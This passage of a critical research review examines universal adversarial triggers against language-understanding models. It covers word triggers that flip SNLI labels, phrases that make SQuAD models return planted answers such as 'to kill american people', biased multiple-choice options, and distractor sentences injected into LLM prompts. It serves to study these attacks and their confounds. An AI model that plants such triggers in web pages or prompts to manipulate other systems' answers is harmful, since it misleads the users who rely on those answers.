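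But the test covered only three words, one model and one correct label, and it did not compare those words with words that are not giveaways. Arockiaraj and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They chose "spaghetti" by hand as a word that might turn entailment into neutral, and it lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 19.6%. A word chosen by intuition can thus cause most of the accuracy loss that a top giveaway word causes. Their random search lowered accuracy further, to 0.6% with "sisters", though that search kept the most damaging of the words it sampled.

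Low accuracy on entailment pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model associates a particular word with a label. Cases in which an added word raised accuracy are better evidence. Adding "because", which often introduces a purpose or reason in neutral hypotheses, raised accuracy on neutral pairs from 88.1% to 95.7%. A learned association between "because" and the neutral label would explain this increase, but confusion alone would not.

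*MINIMAL* searches for triggers using only artificial hypotheses, without premises, and then tests them on real pairs. "Monkeys", "zebras" and "cats" each reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 0.5% and 0.7%, about as low as triggers from a search with premises. An attacker can thus find very effective words without knowing anything about the relation between the two sentences, which suggests that the models respond to the words themselves.

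The same experiments also show that triggers can fail to transfer between models. "Whatsoever" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.6% for ESIM but only to 43% for DA, and "orangutan" reduced accuracy on neutral pairs to 12% for ESIM and 75% for DA. *MINIMAL* searched for triggers using ESIM alone, whereas Wallace and colleagues used both models. If a word works on only one of two models trained on the same data, its effect probably depends partly on that model.

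### The same attack on ELECTRA

Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, tried the attack on ELECTRA-small, which was pretrained on a large amount of general text, unlike ESIM and DA. They found triggers on ESIM, without using ELECTRA's gradients, and put them in front of hypotheses from SNLI's development set. For comparison, they also put random words from SNLI's vocabulary in front of the hypotheses.

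| Correct label | Word added | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | no word | 90.2% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| entailment | random | 71.2% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| entailment | trigger | 25.8% | 32.9% | 41.3% |
| neutral | no word | 7.3% | 86.7% | 6.0% |
| neutral | random | 6.0% | 84.0% | 10.1% |
| neutral | trigger | 0.6% | 25.8% | 73.6% |
| contradiction | no word | 1.3% | 7.6% | 91.1% |
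| contradiction | random | 1.4% | 7.0% | 91.6% |
| contradiction | trigger | 0.6% | 15.8% | 83.6% |

The random words separate the effect of adding any word from the effect of adding a trigger. On entailment pairs, random words lower accuracy by 19 points and triggers lower it by another 45. On neutral pairs, random words lower it by only 3 points and triggers by another 58, so almost the whole effect there depends on the choice of word.

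Verma and Agarwal also calculated how often each word occurs with its most common label. The triggers "nobody" and "cats" each occurred with contradiction 96% of the time, and "no" did so 83% of the time. Random words such as "hands" and "road" occurred with their most common label 38% and 40% of the time, not much more than the one third expected by chance. This difference is what we would expect if giveaway words explain the attack.

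The triggers were weaker against ELECTRA than against the 2019 models, which classified less than 2% of entailment pairs correctly when a trigger was added. This could be because ELECTRA's pretraining makes it less dependent on single words, or because nobody had tuned the triggers to it. The 25.8% figure is an average over several trigger words, and the most effective ones may have reduced accuracy more.

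### Word overlap as a sign of entailment

In all these experiments, triggers were far less effective against contradictions than against the other pairs. Wallace and colleagues suspected that this was because models treat overlap between the premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment. On this view, a trigger can easily remove signs of entailment but can't create them, because it is the same for every pair and so can't repeat the words of each premise.

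The idea came from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which tested whether models assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge," but the wrong answer for the same hypothesis when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge."

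McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples each. In every example, all the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. Predicting entailment from this overlap gives the right answer for half of the examples. The researchers trained DA, ESIM, BERT and a model that uses parse trees on MultiNLI, then tested them on HANS. All four were nearly always right when the answer was entailment. When it wasn't, DA and ESIM scored close to zero, where random guessing would have scored 50%.

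People also found HANS fairly difficult, but they did not favour entailment as the models did. Crowd workers were right 75% of the time when the answer was entailment and 77% when it wasn't.

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. Half of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

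SNLI contains a similar pattern. Dasgupta and colleagues ranked its pairs by word overlap and found that 50.8% of the top 1,000 were entailments, 40.7% neutral and 8.5% contradictions. A model they trained on SNLI mostly answered "entailment" when both sentences had the same words, even for "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman." High overlap is stronger evidence against contradiction than for entailment, though, since many of the top 1,000 pairs were neutral.

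Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, measured how the bias changes with the amount of overlap. They defined overlap as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and tested a BERT model trained on MultiNLI on the whole of SNLI:

| Overlap | Accuracy on entailment pairs | Accuracy on all other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
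| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| above 0% but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |

The strong bias toward entailment exists only when every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. At low overlap, the model has the opposite bias and misses many real entailments.

Wallace and colleagues state that a trigger can't increase overlap, which isn't quite true. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" contains one of the four words in the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", so the overlap is 25%. Adding "nobody" to the hypothesis lowers it to 20%, but adding "a", which occurs in most captions, raises it to 40%. However, no added word can raise the overlap to 100%, because "there", "animals" and "outdoors" remain unmatched. If models are biased towards entailment only at full overlap, a trigger can't exploit that bias in any pair that already has an unmatched word.

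Overlap does much less to explain why entailment pairs are so fragile. When a five-word hypothesis matches the premise completely, adding an unmatched word lowers the overlap to 83%. From the accuracies Rajaee and colleagues reported, one would expect accuracy to drop by about 7 points, but adding "spaghetti" lowered ESIM's by 71. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the reported accuracies come from different pairs, rather than the same pairs with a word added. But the gap is large enough that the choice of word must matter as well.

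The bigger problem is that the attack also mostly failed to change contradictions to neutral, which would have been enough for an attacker. When Arockiaraj and colleagues put "joyously" in front of entailment hypotheses, the model got almost none of them right. In front of contradictions, the same word only lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 59.5%. "Joyously" is clearly a strong sign of neutral for this model, so something in the contradictions must counteract it. The lack of overlap may contribute a little, because in SNLI it favours contradiction over neutral, but a single word changes the overlap only slightly.

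### Giveaway words already in the contradictions

Verma and Agarwal argue instead that contradiction hypotheses already contain many giveaway words, and that an added word can change the prediction only when a hypothesis has none. They counted 312 occurrences of the five most typical words for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment.

This explains the failure to reach either neutral or entailment. If a hypothesis already contains "sleeping" or "cat", "joyously" has to outweigh that word. This could be literally true in DA, which sums a term for each hypothesis word.

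But the counts don't fit the size of the effect very well. Neutral hypotheses had more than twice as many giveaway words as entailment hypotheses, yet ELECTRA's accuracy fell by almost as much on neutral pairs (61 points) as on entailment pairs (64). Most contradictions also contain none of the strongest giveaway words. Dasgupta and colleagues found a negation in only 3.3% of them. The five words most typical of contradiction in the 2018 measurements each occurred in at most 3.2%, so together they can protect at most one contradiction in six. The explanation can work only if it includes the many weaker clues that hypothesis-only models use.

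*MINIMAL* concludes the opposite, that contradictions are robust because they have fewer artifacts. The researchers added words from their artificial texts to real pairs and wrote that entailment words cut accuracy on contradictions from 91% to less than 10%. They seem to have misread their table, because 91% was ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs. Its accuracy on contradictions was 79%.

Compared with the baseline for each label, contradiction words such as "nap" and "olives" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to between 2% and 9%. Entailment words such as "coexist" cut accuracy on contradiction pairs only from 79% to about 70%. The larger effect of contradiction words supports Verma and Agarwal.

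### Contradictions that stay contradictions

Another explanation does not assume a flaw in the model. A contradiction normally remains a contradiction when a detail is added to the hypothesis. If two dogs are running through a field, then "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false, and so is "Joyously, the pets are sitting on a couch." Entailment, however, requires every part of the hypothesis to follow from the premise, so one unsupported detail breaks it. Even a perfect model would therefore be more stable on contradictions than on entailments, except when the added word is one like "not" that can reverse the meaning.

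This explains the results only if the models can notice conflicts between the sentences. Glockner and colleagues tested this ability by changing one word of an SNLI premise to make a hypothesis. "The man is holding a saxophone" might become "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction if both describe the same scene. Of their 8,193 pairs, 7,164 were contradictions. ESIM's accuracy was 65.6% and DA's was 51.9%, compared with an estimated 94.1% for people.

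The models detected some conflicts reliably. When the changed word was a colour, ESIM was right 96.1% of the time and DA 85.0%. When it was an ordinal number, such as "fifth" changed to "16th", ESIM was right 21.0% of the time and DA 2.1%. ESIM's accuracy rose from 40.2% for word pairs that never appeared in SNLI's training contradictions to 98.5% for those that appeared at least 100 times. The models learned to detect these conflicts from the training data, but doing so requires the premise, so a hypothesis-only clue can't explain it.

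The overall scores are also consistent with the two other explanations. The hypotheses overlapped heavily with their premises, which should favour entailment. They were also photo captions with one word changed, so they probably contained fewer of the crowd workers' giveaway words. Glockner and colleagues credit overlap for ESIM's 99.7% on pairs in which a synonym replaced the original word. Their data can't show how much each factor contributed to the errors on contradictions, because overlap and giveaway words changed together.

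### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could vary overlap while keeping the giveaway words by adding each premise to its own hypothesis, as in "Two dogs are running through a field and the pets are sitting on a couch." This is no longer a universal trigger, but the correct answer is still contradiction and "couch" is still present. The model should answer "entailment" much more often if low overlap protects contradictions, but its answers should mostly stay the same if "couch" protects them. Naik and colleagues used a similar idea to lower overlap without adding a negation, by adding "and true is true".

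A second experiment would vary the giveaway words while keeping overlap similar. One could train a hypothesis-only model and divide the contradictions into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. If giveaway words protect contradictions from the trigger, "joyously" should change many more predictions in the second group, even among pairs with the same overlap. If most predictions in that group still don't change, the models are probably relying on conflicts between the premise and the hypothesis.

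Single words do little to lower accuracy on contradictions, but Song and colleagues found that longer triggers can. Using the search method of Wallace and colleagues on ESIM, they lowered accuracy on contradictions from 79.8% to 47.2% with "humans possesses energies" and to 13.4% with "mammals tall beings interact near". The most effective of 256 random five-word strings lowered accuracy only to 53.4%, so the choice of words made a large difference.

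Several of these words are vague in the way that entailment hypotheses often are, and "near" is at the 99.95th percentile for entailment. ESIM may have predicted "entailment" if enough such words can outweigh the evidence for contradiction, but it must have predicted "neutral" if only full overlap can produce an "entailment" prediction. Song and colleagues report only how often the prediction was wrong, so someone would have to run the trigger again to find out which label ESIM predicted.

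## Triggers that plant an answer in reading comprehension

Wallace and colleagues attacked SQuAD models by adding a false answer to the passage and trying to make the model return it. They were considering search engines and home assistants that take answers from web pages, where someone who edits a page could cause a vulgar or malicious reply.

The researchers chose one false answer for each of four kinds of SQuAD question, then searched for words to put around it. They placed the finished trigger, about ten words long, in front of the passage for every question of that kind. One passage mentions that Nikola Tesla walked eight to ten miles a day for exercise. Given the question "Why did he walk?", the model correctly returned "exercise", but with a "why" trigger added to the passage, it returned "to kill american people".

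An attack counted as a success only if the model returned exactly the planted words. The table gives the success rates with and without the surrounding words against the basic BiDAF, the model used in the search.

| Question type | Words before | Planted answer | Words after | Answer alone | Full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| why (155 questions) | why how ; known because : | to kill american people | . | 0.6% | 31.6% |
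| who (1,109) | how ] ] there | donald trump | ; who who did | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| when (713) | ; its time about | january 2014 | when may did british | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| where (478) | ; : ' where | new york | may area where they | 16.9% | 46.7% |

Inserting the planted answer alone is an important baseline, because a model may return "january 2014" for a "when" question even without the other trigger words. BiDAF did so 28.6% of the time, about two thirds of the full trigger's success rate on "when" questions. Searching for the other words made much more difference for "why" questions, where it raised the number of successes from one to 49.

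The rate for "why" questions is low compared with the others, and BiDAF's exact-match score on ordinary "why" questions was also only 32.3%. Reasons are often long phrases without an obvious start and end, so the model probably has trouble returning the exact words, whether an annotator or an attacker chose them.

### Swapping the planted answer

Wallace and colleagues also replaced the planted answers without changing the words around them. "Bomb in the classroom" succeeded on 44.5% of "why" questions, "april 2015" on 45.3% of "when" questions and "los angeles" on 49.2% of "where" questions. An attacker can therefore reuse the surrounding words with a new answer without repeating the search.

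"Jeff dean" succeeded on 40.8% of "who" questions. The paper doesn't make clear whether this is a fall from 48.3%, the rate for the "who" trigger in the table above, or a rise from 34.4%, the rate for the "who" trigger found by searching on two copies of BiDAF.

The replacement answers for "who", "when" and "where" were of the same type as the originals (a person, a date and a city). Putting "los angeles" into the "who" trigger would have shown whether the surrounding words can promote an answer of the wrong type. The "why" result suggests that they sometimes can, because "bomb in the classroom" isn't phrased as a reason but did better than "to kill american people", which expresses a purpose.

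### Other models and the 72% figure

Wallace and colleagues tested the triggers on three models not used in the search. For "why" questions, searching with one copy of BiDAF gave the same trigger as searching with two.

| Question type | Added to the passage | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| why | answer alone | 3.2% | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| why | trigger | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
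| who | answer alone | 14.5% | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| who | trigger from one copy | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| who | trigger from two copies | 28.9% | 7.3% | 33.5% |
| when | answer alone | 19.2% | 26.5% | 7.7% |
| when | trigger from one copy | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| when | trigger from two copies | 25.1% | 24.8% | 18.4% |
| where | answer alone | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| where | trigger from one copy | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
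| where | trigger from two copies | 14.4% | 30.7% | 8.4% |

The triggers transferred unevenly to other models. The "why" trigger worked better on the ELMo model than on the model used to find it, but the ELMo model hardly ever returned "donald trump". QANet returned "january 2014" 20.8% of the time with the first "when" trigger and 19.2% of the time when that answer was inserted without any surrounding words, so almost none of the trigger's success on QANet is due to the search. Searching on two copies of BiDAF raised the success rate in seven of the nine comparisons.

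The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, with triggers causing 72% of "why" questions to be answered "to kill american people". That figure comes from testing a shortened trigger on the ELMo model, though people often quote it as the result of the SQuAD attack. After finding the trigger on BiDAF, Wallace and colleagues deleted words from it and queried the ELMo model to see which deletions helped. The best version, "why how because to kill american people", succeeded on 72.9% of "why" questions, compared with 49.7% for the full trigger. On BiDAF, the full trigger succeeded on 31.6%, and every deletion they tried lowered that rate.

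The 72.9% figure therefore applies to an attacker who can send the target model many questions and observe its answers, not to one who only brings a ready-made trigger. Shortening the triggers raised the best rate on the ELMo model from 30.7% to 51.3% for "where" questions and from 31.4% to 42.8% for "when" questions, but only from 7.3% to 9.5% for "who" questions. Some words in the original triggers evidently helped against BiDAF but made the attack less effective on other models.

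### Changing the order and position

To see how much word order matters, Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around the planted answer ten times. In a separate test, they moved the whole trigger to the end of the passage. Both tests used BiDAF and the triggers from the search on two copies.

| Question type | Original trigger | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best | At the end | Answer alone, at the front |
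|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| why | 31.6% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 37.4% | 0.6% |
| who | 34.4% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% | 13.8% |
| when | 39.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 13.9% | 28.6% |
| where | 42.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 31.6% | 16.9% |

The paper reports that shuffled triggers have a low average success rate, but that the best ordering comes close to the original. This summary fits only the "when" questions. For "who" and "where" questions, even the average shuffled trigger kept about two thirds of the original's advantage over the planted answer alone, so having the right words nearby matters more than their exact order.

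The "why" trigger depends almost entirely on order. The best of ten random shuffles succeeded on only 6.5% of questions. With six words and punctuation marks before the answer, there is an 84% chance that at least one shuffle put "because" directly next to the answer, so moving "because" away from it probably doesn't explain the low success rate. BiDAF probably responds to a longer pattern, such as "because" followed by a colon.

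For "when" questions, the average shuffled trigger was less effective than the date alone. Badly ordered words around an answer can evidently make a model less likely to choose it.

Moving the trigger to the end made the attack more successful on "why" questions and less successful on the others. BiDAF may prefer answers near the start of a passage, or the search may have chosen words that work well just before the passage's first sentence. Testing the planted answer alone at the end would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports that baseline only with the answer at the front.

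### Type matching

Type matching means choosing an answer because its type fits the question word, such as a person for "who". For answers that are named entities, *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) defines a question as solvable this way if the passage contains only one entity of the right type. By this definition, planting "donald trump" in a passage that names one other person makes the shortcut unreliable, because a model then needs some other way to choose between the two names.

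Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, give an example from a SQuAD passage about the film *Spectre*. The question was when hackers got into the e-mail system of Sony Pictures. The passage contains only one date, "November 2014", and BiDAF returned it both for the full question and when the question was just "When".

Wallace and colleagues cite this study for the claim that predictions often stay the same when only the question word remains, but its results are weaker than that suggests. On SQuAD, BiDAF's exact-match score was 67.9% with full questions, 30.7% with the first four words, 14.0% with the first two and 7.0% with only the first. These scores count correct answers rather than unchanged ones, and they include "what" questions, whose first word gives little indication of the answer type. Still, BiDAF can't be answering most questions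 by type matching alone. Sugawara and colleagues examined 60 SQuAD questions by hand and found only ten with a single candidate answer.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) gives the claim more support. The researchers removed unimportant words from inputs one at a time for as long as a model's prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words remained, and people answered less accurately from these than from the full inputs. This shows that models can ignore most of a question, but not that they rely on the question's type, because the remaining words need not include the question word.

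*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports that on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, models kept up to 68% of their normal F1 when given only the first word of each question, and up to 44% when given no question. Returning the first person named in the passage achieved about a third of a trained model's F1 on both Natural Questions and a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions.

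Wallace and colleagues tested whether their triggers exploit type matching by cutting every question down to its question word and attacking BiDAF again. The success rate rose to 100% for "who", "when" and "where" and to 96.0% for "why". They concluded that the models are strongly biased toward the planted answer because it seems to fit the question type.

This test has a confound because every trigger contains the question word, so when the question is shortened to "who", the trigger matches it completely. A model that picks the part of the passage most similar to the question would also choose the trigger, without using answer types. Type matching by itself predicts only that the model returns some person, and many passages name several. The test lacks a comparison that pairs the shortened questions with the planted answer alone. If the model still returned "donald trump" nearly every time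 without "who" beside it, word matching couldn't be the reason.

Word matching probably also explains why the triggers fail on about half of the full questions. Sugawara and colleagues found that 76.3% of SQuAD answers are in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. BiDAF's exact-match score was 71.4% on these questions and 56.6% on the rest. In a full question about hackers and Sony, most of the words point to the real answer and only "when" points to the trigger, so the trigger is more likely to succeed when the other words are removed.

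If this is right, a model that has to account for every part of a question should be harder to fool. Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, built such a model. It divides the question and passage into verbs and the phrases that belong to them, matches each piece of the question to a piece of the passage, and adds up the match scores. They tested it and an ordinary BERT system on the SQuAD triggers:

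| Question type | BERT, F1 | Alignment model, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| why | 76.5 → 59.7 | 75.1 → 71.3 |
| who | 87.1 → 78.5 | 84.7 → 82.7 |
| when | 90.3 → 80.9 | 88.4 → 82.8 |
| where | 84.1 → 75.8 | 83.6 → 81.4 |

The alignment model lost less on all four types, as expected. It also uses BERT to score the matches, so the difference isn't simply due to a better underlying language model. Without the triggers, though, it did slightly worse than BERT.

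BERT seems much less vulnerable than BiDAF. But the triggers came from a search on BiDAF, and a search on BERT might have found stronger ones. Misleading sentences written for individual questions lowered BERT's score much more. On Jia and Liang's distractors, the same BERT system had an F1 of 39.2, compared with 87.8 on ordinary questions.

### Words that usually surround answers

In SNLI, someone could find effective triggers just by counting which words occur with which label. Wallace and colleagues tried something similar for SQuAD. They took the four words before and four words after each correct answer and calculated each word's PMI with the question type.

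Some of the trigger words are predictable. "Because" has the highest PMI of all words before the answers to "why" questions, and "who" has the highest after the answers to "who" questions, as in "Tesla, who...". But "why" and "how", which open the "why" trigger, never occur in the four words before an answer to a "why" question. The triggers from two copies of BiDAF contain 30 words and punctuation marks around the answers, counting repeats. Half are above the 95th percentile for PMI, and five, including "bani" and "evergreen" from the "when" trigger, never occur in the corresponding position.

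BiDAF compares the words of the passage with those of the question, so "why" in the passage can draw attention to the trigger even though writers never put it before a reason. This effect, which this count doesn't measure, may explain why the word works.

To test this more directly, Wallace and colleagues built triggers from high-PMI words. For each question type, they made 20 triggers by drawing words at random from the top ten for each position, then kept the trigger with the best average success rate across five models. The next table compares these triggers with the planted answer alone and with the triggers from two copies of BiDAF. "Other models" is the mean for QANet, BiDAF with ELMo and BiDAF with characters.

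| Question type | Model | Answer alone | High-PMI words | Searched trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| why | BiDAF | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| why | other models | 5.4% | 0.0% | 28.2% |
| who | BiDAF | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| who | other models | 8.6% | 17.4% | 23.2% |
| when | BiDAF | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| when | other models | 17.8% | 21.4% | 22.8% |
| where | BiDAF | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% |
| where | other models | 2.1% | 15.3% | 17.8% |

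On BiDAF, the high-PMI words helped much only for "who" questions. They barely improved on the planted answer alone for "when" and "where" questions, and they failed completely for "why". Wallace and colleagues therefore concluded that simple word associations can't fully explain the SQuAD triggers, unlike the SNLI triggers.

The results for the other models are more favourable to word associations. For "when" and "where", the high-PMI triggers came within three percentage points of the searched ones. This would make sense if the search exploits peculiarities of BiDAF as well as patterns in SQuAD, since only the latter would affect every model trained on SQuAD. However, the comparison somewhat overstates how well the high-PMI triggers work, because Wallace and colleagues used these same models to choose the best of the 20.

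The test was also a poor one for "why" questions. The selected trigger begins "because due police he may to", which leaves five words between "because" and the planted answer. Shuffling had already shown that the "why" trigger works only in the right order, so random arrangements were likely to fail even if "because" is a strong cue. A fairer test would put "because" directly before the answer. The shortened trigger that succeeded on 72.9% of questions does this, but it also has "why how" before "because", and the paper doesn't report a result for "because" alone.

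### Answer options that models prefer for any question

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can look for wrong answers that a model tends to choose regardless of the question. Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) did this in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension* with RACE, a dataset of nearly 100,000 reading exam questions with four options each.

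They collected 8,372 options that belonged to other passages, offered each as an extra choice on 346 questions, and measured how often a model scored it above all four real options. A perfect model would never do so, but the rate was about 80% for some options that refer to other options, such as "all the above". Ordinary sentences could also beat the real options. For example, "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" did so about 34% of the time, averaged over the models.

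In the attack itself, Lin and colleagues replaced one wrong option of each question with one of these sentences or phrases, leaving the passage, the question and the correct option unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of six models trained on RACE:

| Model | Original options | With "A, B and C" | With the movie sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.4% | 9.4% | 38.1% |
| BERT-large | 68.1% | 16.7% | 52.4% |
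| ALBERT-base | 68.3% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| ALBERT-large | 75.2% | 6.4% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 73.8% | 16.6% | 65.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6% | 29.7% | 79.8% |

With "A, B and C", five of the six models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. The attack did not confuse people. Twenty volunteers scored 90% on ten ordinary questions and 94% on ten with an irrelevant option. The slight improvement makes sense because replacing a plausible wrong option with an irrelevant one should make a question easier.

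The comparison with people is not quite fair for "A, B and C", because the models scored each option with the passage and question but without the other options. A model could not know what A, B and C were, so it could only judge whether options of this kind tend to be correct. Exam writers may well use them mostly as correct answers. People saw all four options and could rule out "A, B and C" as soon as they found that one of the three was false.

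The movie sentence is a better test because rejecting it requires only the passage and the question. It had a much smaller effect on the most accurate model, RoBERTa-large, which lost about five points. The sentence is true of almost any passage that isn't about a movie, so the models mistakenly selected a true statement that doesn't answer the question, which is a different failure from selecting a false one.

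The preferences were similar across models, with an average correlation of about 0.76. Lin and colleagues point out that the words in a SQuAD trigger make a model choose the text next to them, while their own method looks for phrases that models choose as answers. They were in effect searching for planted answers that work without trigger words around them.

### Fixed distractors in newer models

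Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent test of such options in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. They gave 28 language models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and replaced one wrong option with "None of the above". Every model did worse, and average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 67.4%.

It isn't clear that the models tended to choose "None of the above". When Tam and colleagues made it the correct answer instead, average accuracy fell to 35.0%, which suggests that models tend not to choose it. A model with this tendency should do better when the phrase replaces a plausible wrong option. Tam and colleagues gave this explanation for a version of Llama 3 8B whose accuracy rose slightly, from 63.2% to 64.1%. Explaining the average loss would require knowing which options the models chose instead of the correct one.

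They also tried "All of the above" as a fifth option, which is closer to what fooled the RACE models. Scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.990, so they concluded that the models are robust to it. But a correlation this high only means that the better models stayed ahead of the worse ones, and it would be just as high if every model had lost 20 points.

Famous names might also make good planted answers. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this with wrong options that were better known than the correct one, as measured by Wikipedia page views. On multi-step questions, replacing randomly chosen wrong options with these famous ones lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made little difference to small open models such as Llama 3 8B, which scored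 44.9% with random options and 45.5% with famous ones.

Abdallah and colleagues rely more on a strong negative correlation between choosing a popular option and being correct. But every wrong option in this test was more popular than the right one, so the correlation would be negative even for a model that made its mistakes at random. The changes in accuracy are better evidence, and they suggest that popularity had a modest effect on the larger models. Fame doesn't seem to have mattered much in the SQuAD attack either, where "jeff dean" did nearly as well as "donald trump" or better, depending on the trigger.

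Fixed sentences can also mislead models that reason before they answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for irrelevant sentences that cause errors when added to any maths problem. They searched on DeepSeek V3 and tested three sentences on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. R1's error rate on 225 problems rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the 4.5% figure counts a problem as an error if any of the three sentences misled the model.

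The sentence in the title, about cats sleeping for most of their lives, had no effect on R1 when used alone, although the abstract reports that it more than doubles the chance of an error. The most effective sentence against R1 was "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", which doubled the error rate. This trigger is the most like a planted answer, but the paper doesn't report how often models actually answered 175. In the paper's example, the answer changes from 171.43 to 160, which is the correct answer. Either the trigger helped or the two numbers are in the wrong order.

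*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) plants answers more directly. For instance, after asking how many months a US senator served before he died, the prompt states that "Five" is true. Only the wrong answer changes between questions and the rest of the wording stays the same, much as when Wallace and colleagues swapped the answers in their triggers. But here the wrong answer suits each question, so the attack is only partly universal.

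Researchers seem less worried about filler text. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a study of how models find answers in long documents, uses repetitions of "The grass is green. The sky is blue." as its easy distractor and compares them with more relevant passages.

Stronger distractors can still greatly reduce accuracy at the end of a prompt, where three of the four BiDAF triggers became weaker. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that distractors placed there lowered accuracy by up to 60%. With difficult distractors, the small reasoning model Qwen-3-8B solved only 4.9% of problems from AIME, a maths competition. After further training against such attacks, it solved 57.8%.

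## Whether the added words change the correct answer

A trigger's successes count as model errors only if the trigger is label-preserving, meaning that adding it doesn't change the correct answer. If "nobody" turns a true hypothesis into a false one, a model that switches from "entailment" to "contradiction" is right, and the attack has exposed no shortcut.

In a targeted attack, the trigger can change the correct answer as long as it doesn't make the target label correct. For example, if the target label is "contradiction" and a trigger turns an entailment pair into a neutral one, a model that answers "contradiction" is still wrong, even though the original label no longer applies.

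Wallace and colleagues scored the attacked texts against the original labels, which assumes that the added words don't change the correct answer. They reported no human labels for the attacked texts, so readers have to judge this assumption from examples.

### Four kinds of attacked text

In an example from Verma and Agarwal, the premise is "A woman in a purple shirt buying food from a street vendor." Adding the trigger "nobody" turns the hypothesis into "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside" and changes the model's answer from entailment to contradiction. A careful reader could ignore "nobody" as a stray word and answer "entailment", or take the text as a garbled version of "nobody makes a purchase" and answer "contradiction". Grammar slightly favours the first reading, because "a woman" is already the subject.

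The reader could also refuse to answer. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines the three labels by whether the hypothesis must be true, must be false or could be either when the premise is true. A string that isn't a sentence fits none of these labels until someone repairs it, and here two repairs give opposite labels. But an SNLI label is whatever most annotators chose, so one could still ask annotators to label the unrepaired text. If they split evenly, it has no correct label, and the model's answer shouldn't count as a success or an error.

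Whether the added word changes the correct answer also depends on the hypothesis. "Nobody" has no grammatical role in "nobody There are animals outdoors", but adding it to "eating lunch outdoors" would produce a real denial. "No" is a worse test word because it turns any hypothesis that starts with "people are" into a grammatical negation.

"Sleeping" has a similar problem. In the neutral example, the hypothesis is that the woman sells bamboo sticks to provide for her family, and the caption describes her talking to two men. If "sleeping" in front of the hypothesis describes the woman, contradiction is the correct answer. All five triggers that Wallace and colleagues list for neutral pairs are either negative words or forms of "sleep", so a lenient reader could accept the model's answer in each case.

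One sentiment trigger from the rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues is "sucks lifeless lifeless". With those words in front of a glowing review, a reader might reasonably call the result mixed. The binary version of SST leaves out neutral sentences, so a text whose rating fell to the middle of the scale would not have qualified for the test. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no opinion of the film, so the original label is much more likely to still be correct.

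The claim that triggers leave the correct answer unchanged is easiest to defend for reading comprehension. These triggers are separate from the sentence that contains the answer, so the passage about Tesla still gives exercise as his reason for walking. Jia and Liang called an added sentence compatible if it did not contradict the correct answer. They checked 100 of their grammatical distractors that had fooled a model and found one that a reader could take as an answer, because their program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". They found none among 100 of their ten-word strings of gibberish.

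They also tested people on the distractors chosen without consulting a model, and human F1 fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%. Nobody seems to have run this test on the 2019 triggers, but they resemble the gibberish. Ungrammatical text apparently does little to change the correct label when it stays outside the sentence the reader has to judge.

One of the SQuAD experiments fails the requirement. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, they also removed the information that made one answer correct. "Donald trump" is a valid answer to "who?", so the 100% success rate in that test doesn't measure how often the model was wrong.

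### Negative words in fact checking

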